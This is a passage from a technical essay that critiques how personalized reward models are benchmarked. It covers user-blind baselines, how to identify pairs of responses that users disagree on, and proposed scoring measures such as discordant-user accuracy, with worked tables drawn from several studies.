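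Gemini-3-Flash wrote both responses from a prompt that included the profile and the rubric's points, with instructions to cover those points in the chosen response and avoid them in the rejected one. Five annotators then rated the responses, and the ones they criticized were rewritten (156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second).

The table shows the accuracy of some of the models.

| Model | Information about the user | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
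|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-1.8B | None | 48.50% | 58.95% | 55.77% |
| InternLM2-7B | None | 65.97% | 71.69% | 74.95% |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 65.45% | 70.88% | 66.76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 67.28% | 70.68% | 73.56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | None | 72.36% | 75.94% | 75.51% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (oracle) | Profile and rubric | 97.78% | 99.09% | 98.60% |

The 75.94% is more useful as a measure of how much of the benchmark a model can solve without a user profile. Ma and colleagues present it as evidence that reward models personalize poorly, but a model that receives no profile can't personalize.

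They think overlap with general preferences explains the above-chance scores, and they give the example of a doctoral student who asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The chosen response recommends talking openly with the supervisor. The rejected one suggests changing the focus of the research and never addresses whether to tell the supervisor. It's hard to see this as a matter of personal taste, since the rejected response wouldn't answer the question for anyone who asked it.

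The annotators scored every response from 1 to 5 on three general qualities and on how well it met the personal rubric, which allows a broader check. The table gives the average score for chosen responses, then for rejected ones.

| Quality | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality and correctness | 4.94 / 4.55 | 4.96 / 4.66 | 4.99 / 4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.99 / 4.53 | 4.97 / 4.63 | 4.98 / 4.50 |
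| Helpfulness | 4.89 / 4.39 | 4.95 / 4.55 | 4.97 / 4.30 |
| Personal rubric | 4.84 / 1.46 | 4.88 / 1.44 | 4.93 / 1.49 |

The rubric scores differ by far the most, as intended. Ma and colleagues also claim that the responses are equivalent in general quality, but the rejected ones score lower on all three general qualities in all three areas.

These smaller differences could still have a large effect on accuracy. In the society questions, for example, the average helpfulness ratings of the chosen and rejected responses differ by 0.67. Suppose the rejected response never gets the higher rating. If every nonzero difference is one point, the ratings differ on 67% of pairs, and a user-blind model that picks the more helpful response on those pairs and guesses on the rest would score about 84%. If every nonzero difference is four points, the maximum, the ratings differ on only 17% of pairs and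 the model would score 58%. Gemini-3-Flash's 75.51% is between these scores, so general helpfulness alone could account for all of its accuracy above chance.

The ratings don't prove that it does. The annotators knew what the asker wanted, so they may have given a response a lower helpfulness score for missing the rubric. That is less likely to explain the lower factuality scores. A direct test would measure user-blind accuracy only on pairs whose responses received the same ratings for all three general qualities. If the responses in those pairs differ only in personal fit, accuracy should fall close to 50%.

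Ma and colleagues interpret the remaining gap to the oracle as personal preference. They have no majority baseline to check this, so the size of the gap depends on which user-blind models they tried, and a stronger one might narrow it. LaMP-QA has 24,333 training questions in these three areas, enough to build similar pairs and train a global reward model on them. No reward model in the study was trained this way, so it's unclear how much of the gap would remain if one were.

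### Adding the profile back

Ma and colleagues found that standard reward models were less accurate when given the raw profile, which they aren't trained to interpret. The profile contains the user's earlier questions, so a model also has to infer what those questions imply about the current one.

To help with that step, the researchers trained a planner, an LLM that predicts the rubric from the question and the profile. When the reward models received the predicted rubric instead of the raw profile, their accuracy returned to its no-profile level and often exceeded it. But the planner was trained on LaMP-QA's questions and rubrics, so it may have learned what people who ask a certain kind of question usually want. Training a second planner to predict the rubric from the question alone would show how much the profile contributed.

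Ma and colleagues also trained five methods with and without a persona, keeping other settings fixed in the paired comparisons they describe. The training data came from Chatbot Arena users, and an LLM summarized each user's past questions into a persona. On the 8-billion-parameter backbone, the persona raised accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject area, and the average gain across all 15 was 2.1 points. On the smaller backbone, it lowered accuracy in 10 of 15, and the average loss across all 15 was 1.3 points. The Bradley-Terry model on the smaller backbone, without the persona, was the best trained model in every subject area.

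Most of these comparisons don't have a clear user-blind baseline. The "without profile" version of the Bradley-Terry model still received some profile-style context, as did that of SynthesizeMe. The description is clearest for Group Preference Optimization, whose version without a persona saw only the question and responses:

| Backbone | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | −0.79 | +2.32 | +4.65 |
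| 8 billion parameters | +1.83 | +0.10 | +0.93 |

Each number is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding the persona. Five of the six are smaller than the roughly 3-point margin of error on a single accuracy. The persona may have helped a little, but the evidence is weak and comes from adapted versions of the methods. The test had only one question per user, so PAL, for example, couldn't learn separate weights for each user and had to predict them from a profile.

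### PersonaFeedback without the persona

Tao and colleagues tested reasoning and chat models with the full persona, with retrieved memories chosen to match the persona's interests, and with no information about the user. Accuracy was consistently highest with the full persona. Retrieved memories mostly gave about the same accuracy as no information, which is similar to the failure of raw profiles in Personalized RewardBench.

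The researchers suggest that the memories were incomplete or distracting. In one case, a user from Northeast China asks what to eat to recover faster after skiing. The system retrieves information about a fat-loss diet but nothing about where the user lives, so the model can't take the cold climate or regional food into account.

Hiding the persona is a fairer test here than it would be for a specially trained reward model, because general-purpose LLMs often answer questions with no information about the user. The improvement is therefore reasonable evidence that the persona itself helped. It could still have helped in a general way, by prompting the model to favor the response with more personal details.

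Tao and colleagues tabulate the accuracies with a persona but show those without one only in a chart. With the persona, GPT-4.1 scored 77.2% on questions written around a persona and 83.2% on general questions, while the verbosity rule scored 70% and 74%. If GPT-4.1 without the persona only matched this rule, the persona added about 7 to 9 points, and less if it did better than the rule. Most of GPT-4.1's lead over random guessing therefore probably doesn't depend on knowing the user.

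### What each comparison supports

| Comparison model | What beating it supports | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Length or format rule | The model uses more than length or layout | That it has learned anything about individual users |
| Off-the-shelf reward model | The model is better suited to this dataset | That it learned how users differ, and not only what they share |
| Another personalized model | The new method predicts choices better than the old one | That either method beats a model that ignores the user |
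| Global reward model, same data and backbone | Adaptation to the dataset doesn't explain the whole gain | That the rest comes from user context and not from the architecture or training method |
| Same architecture, retrained with empty context | Supplying context improves accuracy | That the context has to belong to the user in question |

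## Finding the pairs on which users disagree

Personalization can raise accuracy only on contested pairs, which different users rank in opposite order. If one pair in ten is contested, a 30-point gain on those pairs raises overall accuracy by just 3 points, which is easy to mistake for noise. It therefore helps to find the contested pairs and score them separately. Finding them is easy with simulated users, harder with real people, who sometimes choose by mistake, and harder still if only one person judged each pair.

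*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced early test sets of this kind. It used simulated users because few public datasets contained conflicting preferences. Its method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), relies on a vector inferred from the user's past choices. In its Pets dataset, two users rank four kinds of animal, agreeing on the best and the worst but putting the middle two in opposite order. One version of the dataset contains all comparisons, and the other contains only those on which the users disagree.

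Their second dataset uses UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One simulated user always picks the more helpful response, and the other picks the more honest one. A larger version has four users, each choosing by a different quality. The researchers removed pairs on which all users agreed or had no preference. The table shows accuracy for reward models built on GPT-2.

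| Test set | User-blind model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, all comparisons | 94.9% | 100% |
| Pets, contested pairs only | 63.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four users | 53.5% | 61.5% |

On all the Pets comparisons, the user-blind model is almost as accurate as VPL, but on the contested pairs it is 37 points behind. It still beats 50% there, which Poddar and colleagues attribute to an imbalance in the data that lets a model do well by fitting the majority. On UltraFeedback with two users, a user-blind model can't do better than 50% if both users' choices count equally, so VPL must have distinguished between them to score higher. The four-user result of 61.5% doesn't show that VPL did so, because the test includes pairs with one dissenter out of four, and a user-blind model can get 75% on those.

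Simulated users like these never make mistakes, so any disagreement between them reflects a difference in the preferences the researchers gave them. Two people with the same preferences may still disagree because one of them made a mistake.

### Choosing a threshold

When several people have judged each pair, the evaluator must decide how much disagreement makes a pair contested. Dong and colleagues used two thresholds. Under the first, a pair is contested if any user disagrees with the majority, and under the second, if at least 30% of users do. On Reddit TL;DR, the first threshold gives almost twice as many contested pairs as the second, so claims about contested pairs are hard to interpret unless the threshold is stated.

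The effect of a percentage threshold also depends on the number of judges. With three judges, one dissenter is 33%, so the two thresholds select the same pairs. With four judges, one dissenter is 25%, so a pair needs a 2–2 split to reach 30%. If some pairs have three judges and others five, the evaluator should set a minimum number of judges and randomly draw the same number of votes for every pair.

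Another way to define a contested pair is by strength of preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets with several human judges per pair. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could choose a tie or rate one response as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5, and the paper treated a difference of two or more points between two responses as a significant preference.

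One definition counts a pair as diverging if people disagreed about which response was better, unless everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are diverging. A stricter definition, which requires significant preferences in both directions, covers 11% and 15%, so which dataset has more disagreement depends on the definition.

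### How random error creates contested pairs

Suppose five users have identical tastes, but each independently picks the wrong response 10% of the time. All five choose correctly on 0.9⁵ = 59% of pairs, and they almost never all choose wrongly. They therefore disagree on the other 41% of pairs, even though there is nothing to personalize.

A 30% threshold removes most of these false positives, because two of the five users have to err on the same pair, but it also misses some real disagreement. The table compares both thresholds for users with identical tastes and for users drawn from a population evenly divided on the pair.

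| Judges per pair | Identical tastes, any dissent | Identical tastes, 30% dissent | Evenly divided, any dissent | Evenly divided, 30% dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 27% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% | 94% | 63% |
| 10 | 65% | 7% | 99.8% | 89% |
| 20 | 88% | 1% | almost 100% | 96% |

Each number is the share of pairs that the threshold marks as contested. More judges make the any-dissent rule worse because there are more chances for someone to make a mistake. With 20 judges, it marks 88% of pairs as contested even though everyone has the same tastes. The 30% threshold becomes more reliable as judges are added. Ten judges is a reasonable minimum if the budget allows.

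Choosing pairs by their votes and then scoring a model on the same votes causes a second problem. In the five-user example, a user-blind model that knows the shared taste predicts 90% of all choices. On the 41% of pairs with any dissent, it predicts only 76% of the recorded choices, because the selection concentrates the users' errors in those pairs. An evaluator might mistake the 14-point drop for evidence of individual tastes. If five new users with the same tastes judged the selected pairs, the model would again predict 90% of the choices.

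The solution is to randomly split each pair's judges into two groups, use one group's votes to decide whether the pair is contested, and score the model on the other group's votes. The evaluator can then swap the groups and average the results so that every vote counts toward the score. The Community Alignment prompts with at least ten judges have enough for five in each group.

Leaving out only the vote being scored, as in the leave-one-out baseline, works less well here. On a pair with a 4–1 split, the rule would keep the majority users' choices but drop the dissenter's, because the other four votes are unanimous. If the dissenter really has different tastes, the test omits the choice that a personalized model should predict.

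### What split votes can mean

Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotators' errors. They developed a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, then labeled 50 more from each, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common cause, identified in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, compared with 20% and 22% for an unclear task and 14% and 24% for errors in the responses.

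This is useful evidence that contested pairs often differ in ways people might care about, but the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the pairs. If one response is 356 words long and the other 53, length is a plausible reason for the split, but we don't know whether the people who chose the short one would do so again. If the prompt is unclear, two annotators may have interpreted someone else's request differently, which doesn't imply that they'd want different answers to a request of their own.

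Votes alone can't show why users split on a pair. Saravanan and colleagues showed that the same split can come from lasting differences between users, from inconsistent choices, or from users with no preference who had to pick something. To tell these explanations apart, the evaluator needs both repeated judgments, which reveal lasting differences, and a "no preference" option, which reveals forced choices.

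Doing this for individual pairs takes a lot of data. In their simulation, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 single votes per pair, plus up to 64 repeated judgments and 64 with a "no preference" option. Averaging over all the selected pairs is more practical. The difference between how often two users disagree and how often users disagree with themselves then measures lasting disagreement for the group of pairs.

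This calculation also needs new votes. In the example with five identical users, the original votes on the apparently contested pairs differ 44% of the time because the evaluator selected those pairs for their disagreement. If the users judge the same pairs twice more, two different users disagree 18% of the time, as often as each user disagrees with themselves. The difference is zero, correctly showing that there is nothing to personalize.

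Saravanan and colleagues point out that people can disagree consistently because they apply different evaluation rules or interpret the task differently, not only because their tastes differ. A model that learns these rules and interpretations would predict the annotators' votes better but might not give them more useful answers.

### When each pair has only one judge

PRISM and Chatbot Arena have one judge per pair, so there are no votes to compare. The best option is to recruit more people to judge a random sample of the pairs. They won't know exactly what the original user wanted, but their votes would show roughly how many pairs people disagree on. Without these extra votes, the evaluator has to use a proxy.

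Ryan and colleagues used three filters to build PersonalRewardBench. The first keeps users with at least five pairs, since some choices are used as context for the model and others for testing. The second uses GPT-4o-mini to judge whether reasonable people could disagree about the answer. It removes requests such as sorting a list of numbers, and pairs in which one response is wrong or nonsensical. The researchers labeled 100 examples by hand to develop this filter, and adding worked examples to its prompt raised its accuracy from 77% to 83%.

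The third filter removes pairs on which five LLM judges all agreed, because the better response was probably obvious or the user had probably made a mistake. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B, and each compared the two responses in both orders.

| After this step | Chatbot Arena pairs (users) | PRISM pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
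| At least five pairs per user | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Suitable for personalization | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| LLM judges disagree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

The paper also gives the final number of PRISM users as 723. Half of the users in each dataset were meant for testing, but later filtering changed the proportions and left 89 test users from Chatbot Arena and 378 from PRISM. The models had to predict the last 30% of each test user's choices. The Chatbot Arena accuracies are consistent with a test set of 284 pairs, so one more correct prediction would raise accuracy by about a third of a percentage point.

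### The PersonalRewardBench results

SynthesizeMe, Ryan and colleagues' own method, turns a user's past choices into a prompt. An LLM first tries to explain and predict some of the choices, and the system keeps the explanations that led to correct predictions. The LLM then writes a persona from those explanations. Finally, the system selects past choices to use as examples by testing different sets on choices it held back. The resulting prompt can go to an ordinary LLM judge or to a trained reward model.

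The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. "Shared instructions" means that the smaller models used persona-writing instructions developed with the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Arena 3B | Arena 8B | Arena 70B | PRISM 3B | PRISM 8B | PRISM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLM judges** | | | | | | |
| Default, no user context | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
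| Demographics | – | – | – | 55.0 | 54.1 | 53.9 |
| Memory of past conversations | 52.3 | 58.1 | 57.6 | 50.9 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| SynthesizeMe, examples only | 53.2 | 55.1 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| SynthesizeMe, persona only | 50.9 | 57.4 | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| SynthesizeMe, both | 52.5 | 57.9 | 62.0 | 51.5 | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| Persona only, shared instructions | 54.8 | 59.2 | – | 52.2 | 55.0 | – |
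| Both, shared instructions | 54.8 | 61.6 | – | 52.1 | 55.2 | – |
| **Existing personalized models** | | | | | | |
| Group Preference Optimization | 53.9 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 55.3 | 56.5 | 55.7 |
| VPL | 56.7 | 54.9 | – | 58.3 | 58.2 | – |
| PAL | 60.6 | 56.7 | – | 56.8 | 54.2 | – |
| **Fine-tuned reward models** | | | | | | |
| Bradley-Terry, user-blind | 69.0 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with persona | 69.0 | 67.3 | 72.2 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 64.0 |
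| Bradley-Terry with persona and examples | 66.6 | 69.7 | 72.2 | 61.2 | 62.7 | 63.4 |

The 95% confidence intervals for VPL, PAL and the Bradley-Terry models are ±5.1 to 5.8 points on Chatbot Arena and about ±1.7 points on PRISM. The published intervals for the LLM judges and Group Preference Optimization are narrower, at about ±4.1 points on Chatbot Arena and ±1.2 on PRISM. Counting every pair twice, once in each order, would produce these narrower intervals. If that's the reason, they are too narrow, because two judgments of the same pair aren't independent.

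The user-blind Bradley-Terry model scores higher than every existing personalized model. It leads the best of them by 8 to 13 points on Chatbot Arena and 3 to 8 points on PRISM, and the intervals don't overlap in four of the six columns.

The result shows that learning what people in these datasets generally like helped more than the user context did in these methods. It doesn't show that personalization made those models worse, because the Bradley-Terry model learned from the unfiltered data, while the personalized models need past choices as context and so couldn't learn from users who had made very few. Group Preference Optimization and PAL also kept the underlying LLM fixed.

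Adding SynthesizeMe to the Bradley-Terry model is a fairer comparison, because the training choices and the backbone stay the same. The better of the two versions leads the user-blind model in three of the six columns, by 0.5 to 1.4 points. On Chatbot Arena, the leads amount to two and four pairs. All the leads are well within the confidence intervals, as Ryan and colleagues acknowledge, and picking the better version after seeing the results favors SynthesizeMe. Both versions score slightly below the user-blind model on average across the six columns.

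One possible reason is that the model had little chance to learn how to use a persona, because many training examples had no SynthesizeMe prompt. Only 18% of examples in Chatbot Arena and 59% in PRISM had one, because most of the remaining users had too little data.

SynthesizeMe helped LLM judges more. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the full method raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. The examples account for this gain, since using them alone worked at least as well as the full method, while using the persona alone lowered accuracy slightly.

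The personas also seem fairly generic. Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona strongly matched what a PRISM user had said they wanted from an LLM. With the largest model, 56.1% of personas matched their own user, but 46% to 47% also matched a randomly chosen user.

### Does disagreement among LLM judges identify contested pairs?

LLM judges may disagree because people's tastes differ, but also because a pair is difficult or the two responses are about equally good. They can also agree on a question of taste. For example, the third filter removed a request for films similar to the video game Factorio, even though people could easily answer it differently.

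Zhang and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this. They asked an LLM judge to pick the better response or declare a tie, and checked how often it picked a winner.

| How people voted | Judge picks a winner, MultiPref | Judge picks a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that one response is better | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly call it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences both ways | 76.0% | 65.0% |

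The judge was less decisive when people saw little difference between the responses. When people had strong and opposite preferences, it picked a winner about as often as when they agreed. A judge's uncertainty therefore seems to be a much better sign of near-ties than of contested pairs.

Reward models have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small difference between two scores indicates that people disagree, and found that it did not. They used AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen pair on which people disagree has a smaller score difference than a randomly chosen pair on which they agree. Ordinary reward models got 0.40 to 0.49, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

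Models trained on every annotator's vote to predict a range of scores for each response did somewhat better, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.65 for the proposed versions. These models could help an evaluator choose which pairs to send to more human judges, but they are too inaccurate to replace the judges.

These experiments used one judge or one reward model at a time. The PersonalRewardBench filter uses disagreement among five judges, which may work better. An evaluator could test this by running the filter on MultiPref or Community Alignment and checking whether users disagree more often on the pairs it keeps than on the pairs it removes.

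The Bradley-Terry results show that users aren't evenly divided on the filtered pairs. If they were evenly divided on every pair, a model that ignores who the user is would score about 50%, unless the prompts revealed what the users who wrote them liked. The Bradley-Terry model scored 68% to 72% on Chatbot Arena, so probably at least two-thirds of users would choose the same response on a typical pair.

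The filter also lowers the scores of the judges used in it. On Chatbot Arena, it removed 66% of the pairs that reached it. Suppose that, out of every 100 pairs, a judge agreed with the user on 68, and the filter removed 50 on which all five judges were right and 16 on which all five were wrong. The judge was right on 18 of the remaining 34, so its accuracy falls from 68% to 53%. The judge itself hasn't changed, so the drop doesn't show that it needs information about the user.

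Llama-3.3-70B was one of the five filter judges and is also in the results table. Its default score is therefore artificially low, and a change to its prompt could raise the score even if the added information had nothing to do with the user. The Bradley-Terry model's lead over this judge is also hard to interpret. Its lead over VPL and the other trained models is easier to interpret, since none of them took part in the filter.

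An extreme version of this mistake is to test only on pairs that a user-blind baseline gets wrong, so that the baseline scores 0% by construction. If its errors were all due to users' random mistakes, a model that guesses at random would score 50% on those pairs and appear far better. To avoid this, the evaluator should use models outside the comparison to select the pairs, and also report every model's accuracy on the unfiltered test set.

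### Why all users should judge the same responses

Tests often go wrong earlier, when researchers create the responses. If each user judges only responses written for them, a user-blind model can predict everyone's choices by recognizing tailored writing, as with PersonaFeedback's easy pairs. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having all simulated users in its synthetic dataset judge one shared pool of responses.

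One simple way to use a shared pool is to pair an answer written for Ana with one written for Ben and have both users judge the pair. Both answers are tailored, so a model no longer benefits from detecting tailored writing. If each user prefers their own answer, a user-blind model gets exactly one of the two choices right. If one answer is simply better, both users will probably choose it, and their votes will show that the pair isn't contested.

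In a shared pool, the same response appears in many pairs, so a model could learn during training that a particular response usually wins and use that on a new pair containing it. Eldagla and colleagues prevent this by holding out whole prompts with all their responses. They also drop pairs where a simulated user is nearly indifferent between the two responses, since tiny numerical differences would otherwise decide the label.

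Sharing responses doesn't protect against mistakes in processing the data. Eldagla and colleagues found such a mistake in the code released with LoRe, the personalization method whose paper compared it with VPL and PAL on PRISM. The code stored the chosen response as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list, so only rejected responses appeared with brackets and quotation marks, and a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. Correcting the format lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, and correspondence with its developers indicates that the bug also affected the accuracies in the original paper.

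When several users have judged each pair, the majority baseline can reveal this kind of bug. If a user-blind model scores above that baseline, something in the data is leaking the labels.

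## Scoring by user and by degree of disagreement

A single accuracy figure for a whole test mixes choices that anyone could predict with choices that depend on the user. An evaluator who knows how users voted on each pair can compute several more informative scores from the same predictions.

### Averaging over choices or over users

Suppose the test contains nᵤ choices by user u, and the model predicts cᵤ of them correctly. Pooled accuracy counts every choice equally:

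pooled accuracy = Σ cᵤ / Σ nᵤ.

User-averaged accuracy starts from per-user accuracy, cᵤ / nᵤ, and gives each of the U users the same weight:

user-averaged accuracy = (1/U) · Σ (cᵤ / nᵤ).

Pooled accuracy and user-averaged accuracy are equal if everyone makes the same number of choices. Otherwise, pooled accuracy mostly reflects the heaviest users. If a model predicts 90% of Ana's 90 choices and 40% of Ben's 10, its pooled accuracy is 85% and its user-averaged accuracy is 65%. User-averaged accuracy better shows how well the model serves a typical user, but it is noisier, because Ben's 10 choices count as much as Ana's 90.

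Both measures are standard. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which simulates the verdicts of individual evaluators, also compares each prediction with that evaluator's own label rather than a consensus label. One of its baselines always predicts the most frequent label in the whole task. This baseline is much weaker than the majority baseline because it would score about 50% in a two-way test with shuffled responses.

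### Separating and weighting pairs

Neither average distinguishes contested pairs from consensus pairs, so the evaluator should also compute accuracy on each subset. If a share s of the choices are on contested pairs, then

pooled accuracy = s · (contested-pair accuracy) + (1 − s) · (consensus-pair accuracy).

Poddar and colleagues' contested-only version of the Pets data is an early use of the first term.

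A contested subset needs a threshold, and it treats a 4–1 split like a 3–2 split. Disagreement-weighted accuracy avoids both problems by giving each pair a weight that rises smoothly with disagreement. If a share pᵢ of users choose the first response in pair i, and the model predicts a share aᵢ of the users' choices correctly, then

disagreement-weighted accuracy = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 4pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

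The weight is proportional to the chance that two randomly chosen users disagree about the pair. It is 0 for a unanimous pair, 0.64 for a 4–1 split, 0.96 for a 3–2 split and 1 for an even split.

A user-blind model can still score well above 50% on this measure by predicting the majority choice, which matches four of the five votes on a 4–1 pair. The evaluator therefore has to compute the majority baseline with the same weights.

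### Two users who chose opposite responses

Discordant-user accuracy removes the majority's advantage. The evaluator takes every twosome of users who chose opposite responses in the same pair, and counts how many of the two choices the model predicts correctly:

discordant-user accuracy = (correct predictions in discordant twosomes) / (2 · number of discordant twosomes).

A user-blind model scores exactly 50%. Suppose Ana chose response A and Ben chose response B. The model gives both users the same ranking, so it is right about only Ana if it ranks A first and only Ben if it ranks B first. This holds for every such pair of users, so the average is 50% however well the model judges quality. Under a stricter rule that gives credit only for getting both users right, the model scores 0%.

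If k users chose A and m chose B, they form k · m twosomes of users who disagree. Each user who chose A appears in m twosomes and each user who chose B appears in k, so the two sides contribute equally to the score. On each pair, discordant-user accuracy is therefore the average of the model's accuracy on the winning side and its accuracy on the losing side. If every pair has the same number of voters, discordant-user accuracy also weights pairs as disagreement-weighted accuracy does. The two measures then differ only in how they weight users within a pair. In a 4–1 split, discordant-user accuracy counts the lone dissenter as much as the other four users combined.

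The proof assumes that the model gives both users the same answer. An LLM judge may not, if its answers are partly random or it sees the responses in a different order each time. Suppose it picks A with probability q regardless of the user. Its discordant-user accuracy is still 50% on average, but it gets both users right with probability q(1 − q), which can reach 25%, and both wrong with the same probability. The evaluator should therefore subtract the share of user pairs with both wrong from the share with both right. The difference always equals 2 · (discordant-user accuracy) − 1, so it is zero on average for any user-blind model, random or not.

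The closest published design is in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). They used GPT-4 Turbo to write over 20,000 comparisons in which changing the context reverses the preference. For example, a prompt requests an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favors verified facts about nutrition and history, and another favors discussion of the economic impact on the food industry. A model that ignores the criterion prefers the same essay both times, so it can be right only once. Inferring what Ana wants from her past choices is harder than this task, because the contexts in this dataset describe what to look for. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that the preference is rather easy to judge once the context is known.

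*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) has a test that resembles the stricter rule. The test reverses preferences in a simulated user's history and keeps only cases where every user consistent with the new history would choose the other response. It then measures the share of initially correct predictions that flip. A flip means the model is right for both histories, and a deterministic user-blind model would score 0%.

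### The share of headroom gained

The last measure compares a model's gain with the largest gain possible:

share of headroom gained = (model accuracy − majority baseline) / (consistency ceiling − majority baseline).

Dividing a model's gain by the headroom makes datasets with different amounts of disagreement easier to compare. Dong and colleagues define a similar quantity, "room for personalization", but don't divide by it. Using the baselines estimated earlier, their best method, Personalized RM, gained 66% to 71% of the headroom on P-SOUPS and 20% to 54% on PersonalLLM. On Reddit TL;DR the share is negative because the model scored below the majority baseline.

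The wide range for PersonalLLM comes from uncertainty about its baseline. When headroom is small, an error in the baseline or the ceiling has a large effect on the share of headroom gained. A model 0.6 points above the baseline has gained 20% of the headroom if the headroom is 3 points, but 30% if the true ceiling is one point lower.

Disagreement-weighted accuracy, discordant-user accuracy and the share of headroom gained are derived here from vote counts and the two limits. They are not established metrics, so anyone who reports them should include their formulas.

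### Rescoring the 1,000 pairs

In the earlier example, five users judge 1,000 pairs. They all agree on 700, split 4–1 on 200 and split 3–2 on 100. Suppose a personalized model correctly predicts 98% of choices on the consensus pairs and 80% on the contested ones, and is equally accurate for majority and minority choices in both kinds of split.

| Measure | Majority baseline | Personalized model |
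|---|---|---|
| Pooled accuracy, 5,000 choices | 92% | 92.6% |
| Consensus pairs, 3,500 choices | 100% | 98% |
| Contested pairs, 1,500 choices | 73.3% | 80% |
| Disagreement-weighted accuracy | 71.4% | 80% |
| Users on the losing side, 400 choices | 0% | 80% |
| Discordant-user accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Both discordant users correct | 0% | 60–80% |

The personalized model and the majority baseline have almost the same pooled accuracy, though their predictions differ on 610 of the 5,000 choices. The personalized model correctly predicts 320 choices by users in the minority, all of which the baseline gets wrong. But it gets 290 choices wrong that the baseline gets right: 220 by users in the majority and 70 on consensus pairs. The net gain is 30 correct predictions.

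Contested-pair accuracy shows a clear improvement but not which users benefit. A model could also reach 80% by correctly predicting all of the majority's choices and only a quarter of the minority's. It would still mainly serve the majority, and its discordant-user accuracy would be 62.5%.

Discordant-user accuracy can mislead in the other direction because it doesn't account for the size of each side. A model that correctly predicts every choice on the losing side and 60% of those on the winning side also scores 80%, but its accuracy on contested pairs is 71%, below the majority baseline. Accuracy on the losing side is even easier to inflate, since a user-blind model that always picked the less popular response would score 100%.

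User-averaged accuracy equals pooled accuracy here because all five users judge every pair. Neither shows how errors are distributed across users. If all users dissent equally often, the majority baseline predicts 92% of each user's choices. If one user is in the minority on every contested pair and a second joins them on the 3–2 splits, the baseline scores 70% for the first, 90% for the second and 100% for the other three. The average is still 92%, and only per-user accuracy shows that the first user gets much worse predictions than the rest.

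### The dissenting user in PersonalLLM

Dong and colleagues call someone a minority user if the majority vote matches fewer than half of their choices. Of their eight simulated PersonalLLM users, only user 8 qualifies, with a majority-vote accuracy of 0.33. The table gives per-user accuracy for five methods, with each method's average in the last row.

| User | Global reward model | Variational Preference Learning | Group Preference Optimization | Individual models | Personalized RM |
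|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

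The first three methods have the same average accuracy, but their accuracy for individual users can differ widely. Group Preference Optimization is 46 points more accurate than the global model for user 8 and 36 points less accurate for user 2. Variational Preference Learning matches the global model for every user to two decimal places. Unless someone copied the numbers by mistake, the method probably learned to ignore the user context.

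Personalized RM has the best average accuracy and does at least as well as the global model for every user. For user 8, it raises accuracy from 0.35 to 0.57, which Dong and colleagues describe as only partial success. Even that may be generous, because reversing every prediction of the global model would score about 0.65 for this user. Personalized RM has therefore learned little about user 8 beyond the fact that their preferences are unusual.

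The averages for the last three methods are 4 to 9 points below the overall accuracies the paper reports after training on the largest dataset. The per-user results may come from different training runs, so the pattern across users is more reliable than the exact numbers.

### Accuracy and the popularity of a user's preferences

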